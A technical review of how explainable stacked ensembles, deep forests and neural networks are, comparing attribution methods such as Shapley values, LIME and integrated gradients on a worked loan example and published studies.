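People sometimes argue that a stack of traditional models stays transparent because each part is familiar and the intermediate values have names. This is partly true. A base model predicts a known outcome, such as repayment, so a lender can check how often it is right. Nobody can directly check a hidden unit in a neural network this way, because training gives it no stated target.

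But the names can carry very little information. In a typical stack, every base model predicts the same thing. If five models put an applicant's risk of default at 10%, 15%, 20%, 60% and 70%, all five numbers estimate the same risk, and you can't tell from them why the models disagree. Names can also be wrong. The "fraud" model in the chain above had no data on fraud. Chen and colleagues trained it to predict repayment, like the credit model, and chose its name for the simulation.

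The meta-learner largely determines how much transparency stacking loses. A linear meta-learner takes a weighted sum of the base models' scores, so a stack of decision trees is a weighted forest. A stack of models that each have one curve per feature still has one curve per feature, because a weighted sum of curves is another curve. With a linear meta-learner, stacking therefore loses no more transparency than other ensembles of the same size.

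A nonlinear meta-learner can create interactions that are not in any base model. Suppose one base model uses only income, another uses only debt, and the meta-learner approves a loan only if both predictions are good. The effect of income now depends on debt. In a tree ensemble, a reader can rule out an interaction by checking that two features never appear in the same tree. Checking the base models this way would miss the interaction here, because it is in the meta-learner, which takes their predictions as inputs instead of income and debt.

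Nonlinear meta-learners are harder to read than linear ones and do not always predict better. When Ting and Witten replaced the linear regression with a neural network on a pronunciation dataset, the error rate stayed the same and training took 4,790 seconds instead of 2.9. Pratama and Tseng's credit stack combines five predictions using a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, which has more than 700 weights and constants, while a linear meta-learner would need only five weights and one constant.

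A linear meta-learner does not make unreadable base models readable, and a stack can be hard to read even when each of its base models is readable. In the loan stack, as in the forest of one-question trees, no single part contains the rule "two of three".

### Using explanations as inputs

Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025), in *XStacking*, try to build the explanation into the stack. For each case, they give the meta-learner every base model's Shapley values instead of its prediction. With three base models and 20 features, the meta-learner receives 60 numbers, such as the decision tree's Shapley value for income. This loses little information, since a model's Shapley values add up to its prediction minus its average prediction.

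Garouani and colleagues compared this with ordinary stacking on 29 datasets, using decision trees, linear models and neural networks as base models. The meta-learner was either XGBoost or a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary that can be curved. On the 17 classification datasets, their method was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 with the support vector machine and on 14 with XGBoost. The largest gains they mention are 2.6% on census data and 5.9% on a dataset of vehicles. On the 12 regression datasets, it did better on 11 with the support vector machine. On one of these, a computer activity dataset, the average squared error fell from 22.4 to 11.3. The improvements were statistically significant overall, so Shapley values seem to be useful inputs.

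They also call the method inherently explainable, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They report that the features it ranks as important match what experts would expect, but they don't measure how faithful or useful the explanations are. Both meta-learners can also be opaque themselves. For example, labeling each input with a feature's name doesn't make an XGBoost model with 60 inputs easier to read.

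The names can even be misleading. In the loan stack, base model A's credit for a steady income is 3/8 if debt is low and 1/8 if debt is high. If a tree in the meta-learner splits on whether that credit is above 1/4, it is testing whether income and debt are both good, but a reader would think it was testing income alone.

### What applied stacks explain

Four recent applied papers show how researchers explain stacks. They are too few to represent the field, but they differ in what they explain and how they check it. Two are about credit. Pratama and Tseng combine four boosted models and a neural network on 32,581 loan applications. *Predictive Modelling of Credit Default Risk Using Machine Learning and Ensemble Techniques* (2026) combines logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on 1,000 German credit cases, and uses logistic regression as the meta-learner.

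The other two concern health. *Trustworthy and interpretable stacking via TabNet-driven feature generation for breast cancer diagnosis* (Xia, Chung and colleagues, 2026) feeds a neural network's internal values into two boosted models and combines those models with logistic regression. *Stacked ensemble-based mutagenicity prediction model using multiple modalities with graph attention network* (Liyaqat, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) uses five base models and a neural meta-learner to predict whether a chemical causes mutations.

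| Study | Stack compared with the best single model | What the Shapley values explain | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratama and Tseng | AUC 0.954 against 0.940 | The whole stack, in original features | Several numerical tests |
| *Predictive Modelling of Credit Default Risk* | AUC 0.761 against 0.749, not significant | The whole stack, in original features | Agreement with principles of credit analysis |
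| Xia and colleagues | Accuracy 94.5% against 95.6%, when both use only the original features | The meta-learner and each base model separately | Agreement with research on tumours |
| Liyaqat and colleagues | No comparison with single base models | The base models' outputs, then the features of one base model | No test |

Stacking itself added little accuracy. Xia and colleagues' complete system reached 97.8%, against 95.6% for the neural network alone, but most of that gain seems to come from giving the two boosted models different inputs. When both received the same network values, averaging their predictions gave 96.1% accuracy, and adding the logistic regression meta-learner lowered this to 95.7%.

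In the larger credit study, the gain in AUC was statistically significant but had almost no effect on decisions. Out of 6,517 test applications, the stack caught six more defaults than a random forest and refused four fewer good applicants. Even if a missed default cost ten times as much as a wrong refusal, the stack would reduce the total cost by only 1.7%. A lender could use the forest alone and lose very little.

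Explaining the parts separately left gaps. Liyaqat and colleagues found that one boosted model, LightGBM, influenced their meta-learner most, so they examined its features. Their explanation omits the features of the other four base models, which also affect the final output. The three most important features in LightGBM were numbered positions in a vector produced by a neural network, such as "emb_295". In one of the two boosted models in the breast cancer stack, the third most important feature was also a value from inside a neural network. A chemist or doctor cannot act on such a value without a further explanation of the network.

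Treating the whole stack as one function, as both credit studies do, avoids these gaps. But only Pratama and Tseng measured how reliable the results were. They compared Shapley values with LIME and found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh by Shapley values. The methods measure somewhat different things, so this does not prove either one wrong, but the top reason a lender reports for a refusal could depend on which method it uses.

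They also grouped similar applicants and found that attributions within a group varied widely. In another measure, income raised the predicted risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which they compare to a coin flip. This is less worrying than they suggest, because any sound attribution method might show the same split when some people earn more than the baseline cases and others earn less.

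The worst failure came when Pratama and Tseng asked a small language model to turn the attributions into a written reason. In the one case they examined, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the stack estimated a 94% risk of default. The text gave the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as the reasons, but according to the attributions, all three slightly lowered the risk. The text did not mention the size of the loan, which had raised the risk most. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the text read well enough that a loan officer might not have noticed the errors. Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking that each factor in the text matches the attributions in name and direction, and using a fixed template when one does not.

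Tracing a decision back to the original features may still not reveal the facts about the applicant that led to it. In the same study, a record of past default ranked sixteenth out of 17 inputs. Pratama and Tseng's explanation is that the loan grade, which ranked second, already reflects the applicant's credit history. Someone assigned the grade before the stack received the data, so it is in effect the output of an earlier model. An applicant who learns that a poor grade led to the refusal would still not know what led to the grade.

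## Cascades of forests: many layers without neurons

The stacks in the previous section had two levels. A cascade forest, or deep forest, can have many, each made of ordinary decision trees. It comes close to isolating the effect of depth on readability, since a person can read each tree and only the number of levels grows.

In *Deep Forest*, Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ji Feng build each level from eight forests of 500 trees. Four are random forests, and four are completely random forests, whose trees choose the feature for each question at random and grow until every leaf holds a single class. Each forest estimates a probability for every class, so with two classes, approve and refuse, a level produces 16 numbers. The next level receives these numbers together with the applicant's original features. Training adds levels until another one brings no significant gain on held-out cases, and the final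 prediction averages the estimates from the last level's forests. On 25,000 film reviews, training stopped after nine levels, with 36,000 trees in total.

Utkin and Ryabinin (2017), in *A Siamese Deep Forest*, write that a cascade differs from ordinary stacking because it passes the original features on to every level. Zhou and Feng add that stacks easily overfit beyond two levels. On three small tabular datasets, their cascade was 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than a random forest. On small colour photographs, it reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the best neural network.

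### What extra levels can add

Suppose the outcome depends only on whether an odd number of 20 yes/no features are yes. A single tree needs a leaf for every combination of features, or 1,048,576 leaves. A chain of 20 small trees can compute the same outcome with 78 leaves in total. The first tree splits on one feature, and each later tree splits on the previous tree's output and one new feature.

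In *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that this gap grows exponentially with the number of features, and that a forest of small trees also needs exponentially many leaves. In a test with eight features of four values each, a chain of four trees reached 99% accuracy with 63 leaves, while a forest of 19 trees needed 51,972. They had to choose the data carefully, because greedy training gets no guidance towards such a pattern when all combinations of feature values are equally common.

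The chain is also easier to read than the single tree, because the value passed along has a plain meaning (whether the count so far is odd). Adding levels therefore need not make a model hard to read if a person can say what each intermediate value stands for.

Experiments on real datasets give little reason to build many levels. In *Analyzing the tree-layer structure of Deep Forests*, Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2020) compared cascades of different sizes on seven datasets and found that one or two levels were often best. On the classification tasks, a cascade with two levels and 200 trees in total roughly matched the default design. The exception was house prices, where two to six levels worked best. *Enhance and Reuse* (2026) tests a cascade that adds more made-up features per level than the original design. Its error fell and then rose as the cascade deepened, though reusing features from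 earlier levels reduced this overfitting.

### Why the forest's tools fail at the second level

Suppose the first level of a loan cascade is the forest of three one-question trees. It gives an applicant with three good answers a probability of 0.75, one with two good answers 0.58, one with a single good answer 0.42, and one with none 0.25. A second-level tree can ask about income, debt, payment record or this probability. Asking about any one of the original features lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.375, while asking whether the probability is above 0.5 lowers it to zero. Training therefore picks the question about the probability, and the tree needs no other.

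This tree has one question and two leaves, and it classifies everyone correctly. But for the applicant (yes, yes, no), its path contributions give +0.5 to the made-up feature and nothing to income, debt or payment record. Impurity importance also goes entirely to the made-up feature. The applicant would learn only that the first level leaned towards approval.

Larger cascades behave in much the same way. In a simplified version with one tree per level, Arnould and colleagues found that the second tree made its first cut on a made-up feature in every dataset. *Depth is More Powerful than Width with Prediction Concatenation in Deep Forest* (Lyu, He and Zhou, 2022) measured how many layers of questions, from the top of a second-level tree, used only the first level's prediction. The average was about 2.4 with 200 training cases and 5 with 50,000. Later trees relied on the first level's prediction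 for more layers when it was more accurate, so they use the original features least where the cascade works best.

### Tracing credit back through the training cases

He and colleagues repair the path contributions using the fact that each made-up feature is itself a forest's prediction. That prediction already splits into a base rate plus a contribution *c*ₖ for each original feature *k*. Their estimation step takes a question about a made-up feature and compares the training cases before and after it:

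*e*ₖ = average *c*ₖ of the cases on the applicant's side − average *c*ₖ of all cases that reached the question.

In the first level of the loan cascade, each good answer contributes +1/12 and each bad answer −1/12. Over all 80 past cases, these contributions average zero for every feature. Among the 40 cases with a probability above 0.5, three quarters have a steady income, so the average contribution of income is 1/24. The averages for debt and payment record are also 1/24, and the three estimates add up to 1/8.

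The true change is larger than the estimate because the first level's probabilities are less extreme than the outcomes. The share of approved cases rises from 0.5 to 1 at this question. He and colleagues justify the estimate by noting that forest predictions tend to approach the truth as data accumulate, but some error always remains and could build up from level to level. A calibration step therefore makes the credits add up to the true change, Δ. Here it multiplies each estimate by four, so each feature gets 1/6.

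The adjustment is harder when the estimates have different signs. Suppose they are +0.10, +0.02 and −0.10, and the true change is +0.35:

| Method | Income | Debt | Payment record | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Multiply all by one factor | +1.75 | +0.35 | −1.75 | +0.35 |
| Share out the gap by absolute size | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| Partial calibration | +0.375 | +0.075 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

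Multiplying by one factor, as the rescale rule for stacks does, produces absurd numbers when the estimates nearly cancel. Sharing out the gap by absolute size can turn a negative credit positive, and the most negative estimate then gets the largest increase. He and colleagues therefore adjust only the set *S* of features whose estimates have the same sign as Δ:

credit of *k* = *e*ₖ × [1 + (Δ − sum of all estimates) ÷ (sum of the estimates in *S*)].

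The other features keep their estimates. This expresses the second level's output in terms of the original features, so the same two steps work for each later level. Finally, the method averages over the forests in the last level.

The repair can still go wrong for an individual. In the loan cascade, the applicant (yes, yes, no) gets +1/6 for a blemished payment record because the estimate averages over everyone on the applicant's side of the question, and most of them have clean records. All approved applicants get the same three numbers.

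Trees that split on original features reduce the error. Suppose another second-level tree splits on the payment record first, because the random draw left out the first level's probability, and then splits on that probability. For this applicant, the record gets −0.25 and income and debt get +0.375 each. Averaged over the two trees, income and debt get +0.27 each and the record gets −0.04. The record's sign is now right, but the result depends on how often the trees happen to split on the original features.

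### How well the repaired scores do

He and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, with four forests of 50 trees per level and at most five questions on a path. One outcome was sin 2π*x*₁ + cos 2π*x*₂, in which the two features do not interact. As the cascade grew to eight levels, its predictions and the contributions became more detailed. The contribution of *x*₁ varied only with *x*₁ in the first level, but also with *x*₂ in the last. He and colleagues concede that this may not reflect how the data arose, so an interaction that appears in the deeper levels may be an artifact of the model.

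A second simulation had three classes, two relevant features that do interact, 100 irrelevant ones and only 200 training cases. The contributions were vague in the first level and much clearer in the fourth. For one test point, the probability of the predicted class rose from a base rate of 0.24 to 0.88, with the first relevant feature adding 0.24 and the second adding 0.28. The remaining 0.12, nearly a fifth of the rise, must come from the irrelevant features, which He and colleagues describe as contributing little.

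They also computed importance scores from the contributions using Li and colleagues' formula, which averages contribution times outcome, and used AUC to measure how well the scores separate relevant from irrelevant features. The simulated dataset follows Li and colleagues' design, with five relevant features out of 50. In the real datasets, half of the features are shuffled copies of the other half.

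| Dataset | Forest: impurity importance | Forest: corrected with out-of-bag cases | Cascade: shuffling | Cascade: credit traced back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Vehicle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Segment | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Phishing | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

On two further datasets, all the impurity-based scores were perfect. The traced scores are clearly useful, but their small lead over the corrected forest may have nothing to do with the extra levels. The cascade's trees had at most eight questions on a path, while the forest's 200 trees were fully grown, and shallower trees reduce the bias of impurity importance by themselves. Partial calibration also mattered less than the reasoning for it suggests. It scored at most 0.01 higher than sharing out the gap by absolute size, though multiplying by one factor did noticeably worse,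 scoring 0.84 on the vehicle data.

He and colleagues note that no quantitative measure exists for contributions to a single prediction, and offer the good importance scores as indirect evidence for the contributions. The loan cascade shows why this evidence is weak. In the version with one second-level tree, the importance scores of income, debt and payment record are correctly equal, at 1/12 each. Yet the applicant (yes, yes, no) gets a positive contribution from a blemished record.

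To a user, the output looks like any other list of contributions. In a cascade that predicts daily bike rentals, a temperature of 17°C on 7 December 2011 lowered the prediction by 1,479 rentals, and high humidity by 244. The user can't tell from the list at what temperature the effect would change, or whether it depends on the humidity.

### Cutting rules instead

Kim, Jeong and Ko (2020), in *Interpretation and Simplification of Deep Forest*, try to keep the rules and make them fewer. They treat each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a rule and score it by how much the class probabilities change along it. They then give more weight to rules that use frequently occurring features, and delete the lowest-scoring rules in each forest. These are the results for their own cascade when they kept about 60% of the rules, or about 70% on the iris and breast cancer data:

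| Dataset | Rules before | Rules after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 4,600 | 3,300 | 100% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | 6,300 | 4,400 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Portraits | 59,500 | 36,200 | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 80,000 | 50,000 | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Facial expressions | 120,000 | 70,000 | 93.6% | 91.1% |

The deletions save memory but do not make the model readable. The iris dataset has 150 flowers with four measurements each, so 3,300 rules is 22 per flower. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not fully transparent because so many rules remain.

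The remaining rules are also hard to interpret individually. Each level of this cascade after the first receives only the previous level's outputs, so its rules don't use the original features. The contribution charts for irises cover two forests in the first level, which does use the original features.

Rule elimination keeps conditions that the model uses, but there are thousands of them and most concern other forests' predictions. The method of He and colleagues gives one number per original feature, but no conditions that an applicant could check. Neither method recovers the "two of three" rule from the loan cascade, although the rule is short and the cascade follows it exactly.

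Later papers seem to have relied mainly on general-purpose explanation tools or on trees' reputation for being readable. *Deep Forest with SHapley additive explanations on detailed risky driving behavior data* (2025) uses SHAP to explain a cascade that predicts freeway crashes. Treating the whole cascade as one function would keep its made-up features out of the explanation, but TreeSHAP's shortcut for sums of trees does not cover trees that feed into other trees. *Deep quantile forests for high dimensional data* (2026) claims "enhanced interpretability" over earlier deep methods for estimating quantiles. The first trees in a cascade do split on named features, which a neural network does not do, but this advantage largely disappears at the second level.

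## Neural networks explained from the outside

A person can read any single question in a cascade forest, even if the forest has too many to follow. A neural network computes with weights and sums instead of questions, so most methods for explaining one run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs.

The loan network in the first table had one hidden unit and a threshold. With a second hidden unit, a network can output the decision directly. Let *s* be the number of yes answers, and let relu turn negative values into zero, as before. Then

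output = relu(*s* − 1) − relu(*s* − 2).

| Number of yes answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network's output matches the lender's decision for every applicant, so the Shapley values for (yes, yes, no) are again +1/3, +1/3 and −1/6. Anyone who can run the network on the eight applicants can calculate these values without knowing how many hidden units it has.

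Explaining a network from the outside means treating it as a black box, which works for any classifier. Four methods from 2016 and 2017 are still common for networks. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the outputs, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also use the weights.

### Fitting a line to the outputs

LIME creates many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 1,000 copies per case to explain models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by truck or ship.

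Small random changes to the three answers of (yes, yes, no) move *s* slightly above or below 2. Above 2 the loan network's output stays at 1, and below 2 it falls as fast as *s* does. The straight line that best fits the output on both sides of 2 has a slope of 1/2, so every feature gets a coefficient of 1/2. The payment record gets the same coefficient as income, although a clean record would not change the output and losing the steady income would lead to a rejection.

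KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but it makes its copies as interventional TreeSHAP does, keeping the applicant's values for some set *S* of the features and filling in the rest from background cases. With *M* features in total, the set has the weight

(*M* − 1) ÷ [number of sets of that size × |*S*| × (*M* − |*S*|)],

which makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values if the fit includes every set. In the loan example, all six sets of one or two features have the weight 1/3. Keeping them changes the average output from its starting value of 0.5 as follows:

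| Features kept | Income | Debt | Record | Income and debt | Income and record | Debt and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average output | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

KernelSHAP assigns each feature a number so that the numbers for each set of features add up as nearly as possible to the change for that set. The three numbers must add up to exactly 0.5, the change when the applicant keeps every value. No three numbers match every change exactly, because the first three changes add up to only 0.25. The closest fit is 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6.

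With many features, nobody can try every set. The freight models had 47 features, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ sets. Balfaqih and Arief sampled 400 sets and filled in the missing values from 25 background cases, so explaining each shipment took 10,000 runs of the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit decisions with 100 background cases.

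Sampling also makes the explanation vary. In one example, a neural network confidently rejected a loan applicant. The first run of KernelSHAP gave loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. A second run on the same network and applicant gave savings, checking account and credit history. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, pairs of runs with different random backgrounds gave different top features 42.9% of the time for this type of network. On two small datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

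Some practitioners replace the random background with the averages of a few clusters of cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better, but moved the results away from those computed with the full training data. Getting the same explanation from repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that it is right. TreeSHAP is less affected by this problem because it doesn't need to sample feature sets and is fast enough to use far more background cases.

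### Following the network's slopes

The gradient of a network measures how fast the output changes as each feature increases slightly. Backpropagation computes it exactly by working back from the output through the layers, which requires the weights.

For (yes, yes, no), the loan network has no single gradient. The slope is 1 if *s* falls and 0 if it rises, so software has to pick one. For (yes, yes, yes), all three slopes are 0, although the good answers are the reason for the approval. The output has stopped responding to small changes, which is called saturation.

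Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline *b* to the case *x*:

credit of feature *j* = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × average slope for *j* between *b* and *x*.

The baseline is an applicant with three answers of no. Along the line from there to (yes, yes, no), *s* rises from 0 to 2. The slope of the output with respect to *s* is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so it averages 1/2. Income and debt each get a credit of 1/2, and the payment record gets 0 because it is no at both ends. The credits add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs.

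DeepLIFT compares each unit's value for the case with its value for the baseline. In this example, the first hidden unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. The output changes half as much as the input, so DeepLIFT credits income and debt with half of their change. The second hidden unit outputs 0 both times and contributes nothing. The result is again 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The rescale rule for stacks extends this calculation to other kinds of model.

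Both methods can differ from Shapley values. With (no, no, yes) as the baseline, *s* rises from 1 to 2 and the slope is 1 all the way, so both methods give +1, +1 and −1. The Shapley values are +2/3, +2/3 and −1/3. The results differ because Shapley values use only combinations of the two applicants' actual answers, while integrated gradients passes through imaginary applicants who have, say, half a steady income. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes common situations in which Shapley values and integrated gradients agree and others in which they don't. They agree, for example, when the model adds up one term per feature.

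The same network and the same applicant can therefore have all of these explanations:

| Method | What it needs | Income | Debt | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, small changes | Outputs | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| KernelSHAP, eight background applicants | Outputs | +1/3 | +1/3 | −1/6 |
| Gradient | Weights | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of three noes | Weights | +1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
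| DeepLIFT, averaged over eight baselines | Weights and the value of every unit | +5/16 | +5/16 | −1/8 |

The signs for the payment record differ because LIME estimates how a better record would change the output, while KernelSHAP compares the applicant's blemished record with the average one. The last row approximates the KernelSHAP row and differs from it partly because it follows the convention of Chen and colleagues that a unit whose value does not change passes back no credit.

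### The choice of baseline

A feature that matches the baseline gets no credit, like the payment record above. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in images. They trained a network to classify small colour photographs and explained its outputs by comparing each photograph with an all-black image, a common baseline. Dark pixels got very little credit, even where they were an important part of the object.

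Explaining an image classifier's output relative to a single baseline image gave dark pixels too little of the attribution. Averaging over 1,000 random training images as baselines gave them a large share, which the researchers judged more sensible, partly by eye. The bias also appeared with integrated gradients and with the black-box method IME, so it comes from the single baseline.

The tests used to compare attribution methods have a similar weakness. A deletion test, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on their credit models, also needs values to replace the top-ranked features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on such tests depends heavily on the replacement values. The choice of test also affects the ranking. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compared two methods on about 1,480 cases. One method did better on a test that inserts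 the top-ranked features one by one, the other did better on measures of overlap with a marked region, and the deletion test found no difference.

### Randomised networks and noisy slopes

An attribution that stays the same when the network changes completely cannot be explaining the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this principle to test attributions for image networks in two ways. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the attribution changes. The second compares attributions for a properly trained network with those for a network trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images.

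Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values when passing gradients back through each ReLU unit, barely changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

In integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. The formula multiplies each slope by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. In the loan example, with a baseline of three noes, the payment record would get 0 from any network because it matches the baseline.

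Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's explanations do change when the network's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Its failure in the original test may therefore be partly due to images in which any network would respond to the same edges.

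David Balduzzi and colleagues found in 2017 that gradients fluctuate more sharply from one input to the next as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that this may be why many attribution maps look speckled. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) disputes such accounts as unproven and proposes that the speckles come from irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out.

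Depth can make a network's slope at one point useless for predicting the effect of a moderate change in the input. In a constructed example, a layer of two hidden units computes 2 relu(*x*) − 4 relu(*x* − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. Feeding the result into an identical layer doubles the number of rises and falls. After ten such layers, with only 20 hidden units in all, the output rises and falls 512 times between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the slope is always +1,024 or −1,024. Trained networks are rarely this extreme. A method that compares outputs at two points does not rely on the slope, but it misses everything in between.

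### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

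A user may want to know how a small change in one feature would affect the output, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. According to the theorem, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to answer better than random guessing. More precisely, the lowest chance of a correct answer among models for which one answer is right, plus the lowest chance among models for which the other is right, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

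The proof keeps a model fixed near the applicant and changes it further away. Consider two models that score applicants by income only, and a background in which half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $80,000:

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $45,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $55,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $80,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

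The average background score is 0.2 in both models, so any complete method assigns income an attribution of +0.3 in both. But earning $5,000 more would help the applicant in model A and hurt them in model B.

As stated, the theorem does not cover tree ensembles, because it assumes that the class contains continuous functions made of sloping straight pieces, such as ReLU networks. A tree's output is flat between its cut-offs, and *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes a boosted model as a sum of such piecewise-constant leaf values. But the same construction works with trees. A single tree with five leaves, one for each row of the table, can reproduce model A, and another can reproduce model B. Interventional TreeSHAP would give an attribution of +0.3 to income in both, so tree models can have the same problem.

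Some tree models avoid this problem. If each tree in a boosted model splits only once, a reader can look at the income curve and see whether it rises or falls at $50,000. A monotonicity constraint rules out both model A and model B, because their scores go up and down. For a deep ensemble or network without such constraints, the only option is to run the model with a higher income, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. That is only twice as many as KernelSHAP used for one shipment.

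They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of a small change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but none of the methods did well on the image datasets.

These results seem partly due to the test's assumption that a higher attribution means increasing the feature raises the output. That assumption fails even in a linear model where income always helps, because applicants with below-average incomes have negative Shapley values for income. This may also be why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no feature is then below its baseline value. People do read attributions this way, however, so the test describes a real risk.

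A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features inside a network with the effects of changing those features directly. For a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects and at about zero with their direction. The classifier's own weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction.

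### Trees and networks on the same data

None of this shows whether trees and networks trained on the same data get similar explanations in practice. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared Shapley values for cases on which the models made the same decision. The measure is the rank correlation between two models' feature rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated:

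| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.51 | 47% |

Explanations of two neural networks agree with each other only slightly more than a network's explanation agrees with a tree model's. Different networks reach the same decisions by relying on different features, so there is no typical network explanation to compare with a typical tree explanation. Thackshanaramana attributes this variation to the random starting weights and the order of the training cases, and treats it as separate from the differences between model families.

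The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers the strongest evidence for that gap is less convincing. Retraining XGBoost with different random seeds gave perfect agreement, but XGBoost makes no random draws with its default settings, so it probably produced the same model each time.

Balfaqih and Arief retrained their freight models on 20 different random splits of the data and compared the five most important features across splits. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for a random forest, so the lists usually shared four or five features. One of the neural networks averaged 0.38, or two or three shared features. Logistic regression gave the most stable ranking of all 47 features, because the trees ranked the many unimportant features almost at random.

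The largest network, with three hidden layers of 64 units, had attributions closer to those of the trees than the smaller networks did. It relied mostly on a shipment's quantity, price, weight and value, while the smaller networks and logistic regression relied more on the destination country. The models that relied more on shipment details were also more accurate.

The attributions also passed a deletion test. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Replacing LIME's top five changed it by 16.3 points. These results do not conflict with the theorem, which concerns small changes around the actual case. The test moves features to their average values, which is close to the comparison that Shapley values make.

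One freight dataset cannot establish that trees generally have more stable explanations. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) is a much broader study of tabular data, covering linear models, trees, forests, boosted trees and several attribution methods for neural networks. The explanations were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. No method was consistently the most stable, and more accurate models did not have more stable explanations.

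Correlated features make trees unstable as well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and still order every pair of features. In their idealised account of boosting, whichever of two correlated features is used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation. That is 2.8 times as much when ρ is 0.8. In a random forest, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because each tree chooses independently. In a neural network, it depends on the starting weights. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

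Their remedy is to average the Shapley values of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Features that carry the same information then rank equally. A lender could use the average to learn which features matter in its data, but the average may not describe whichever of those models it uses to decide on applicants.

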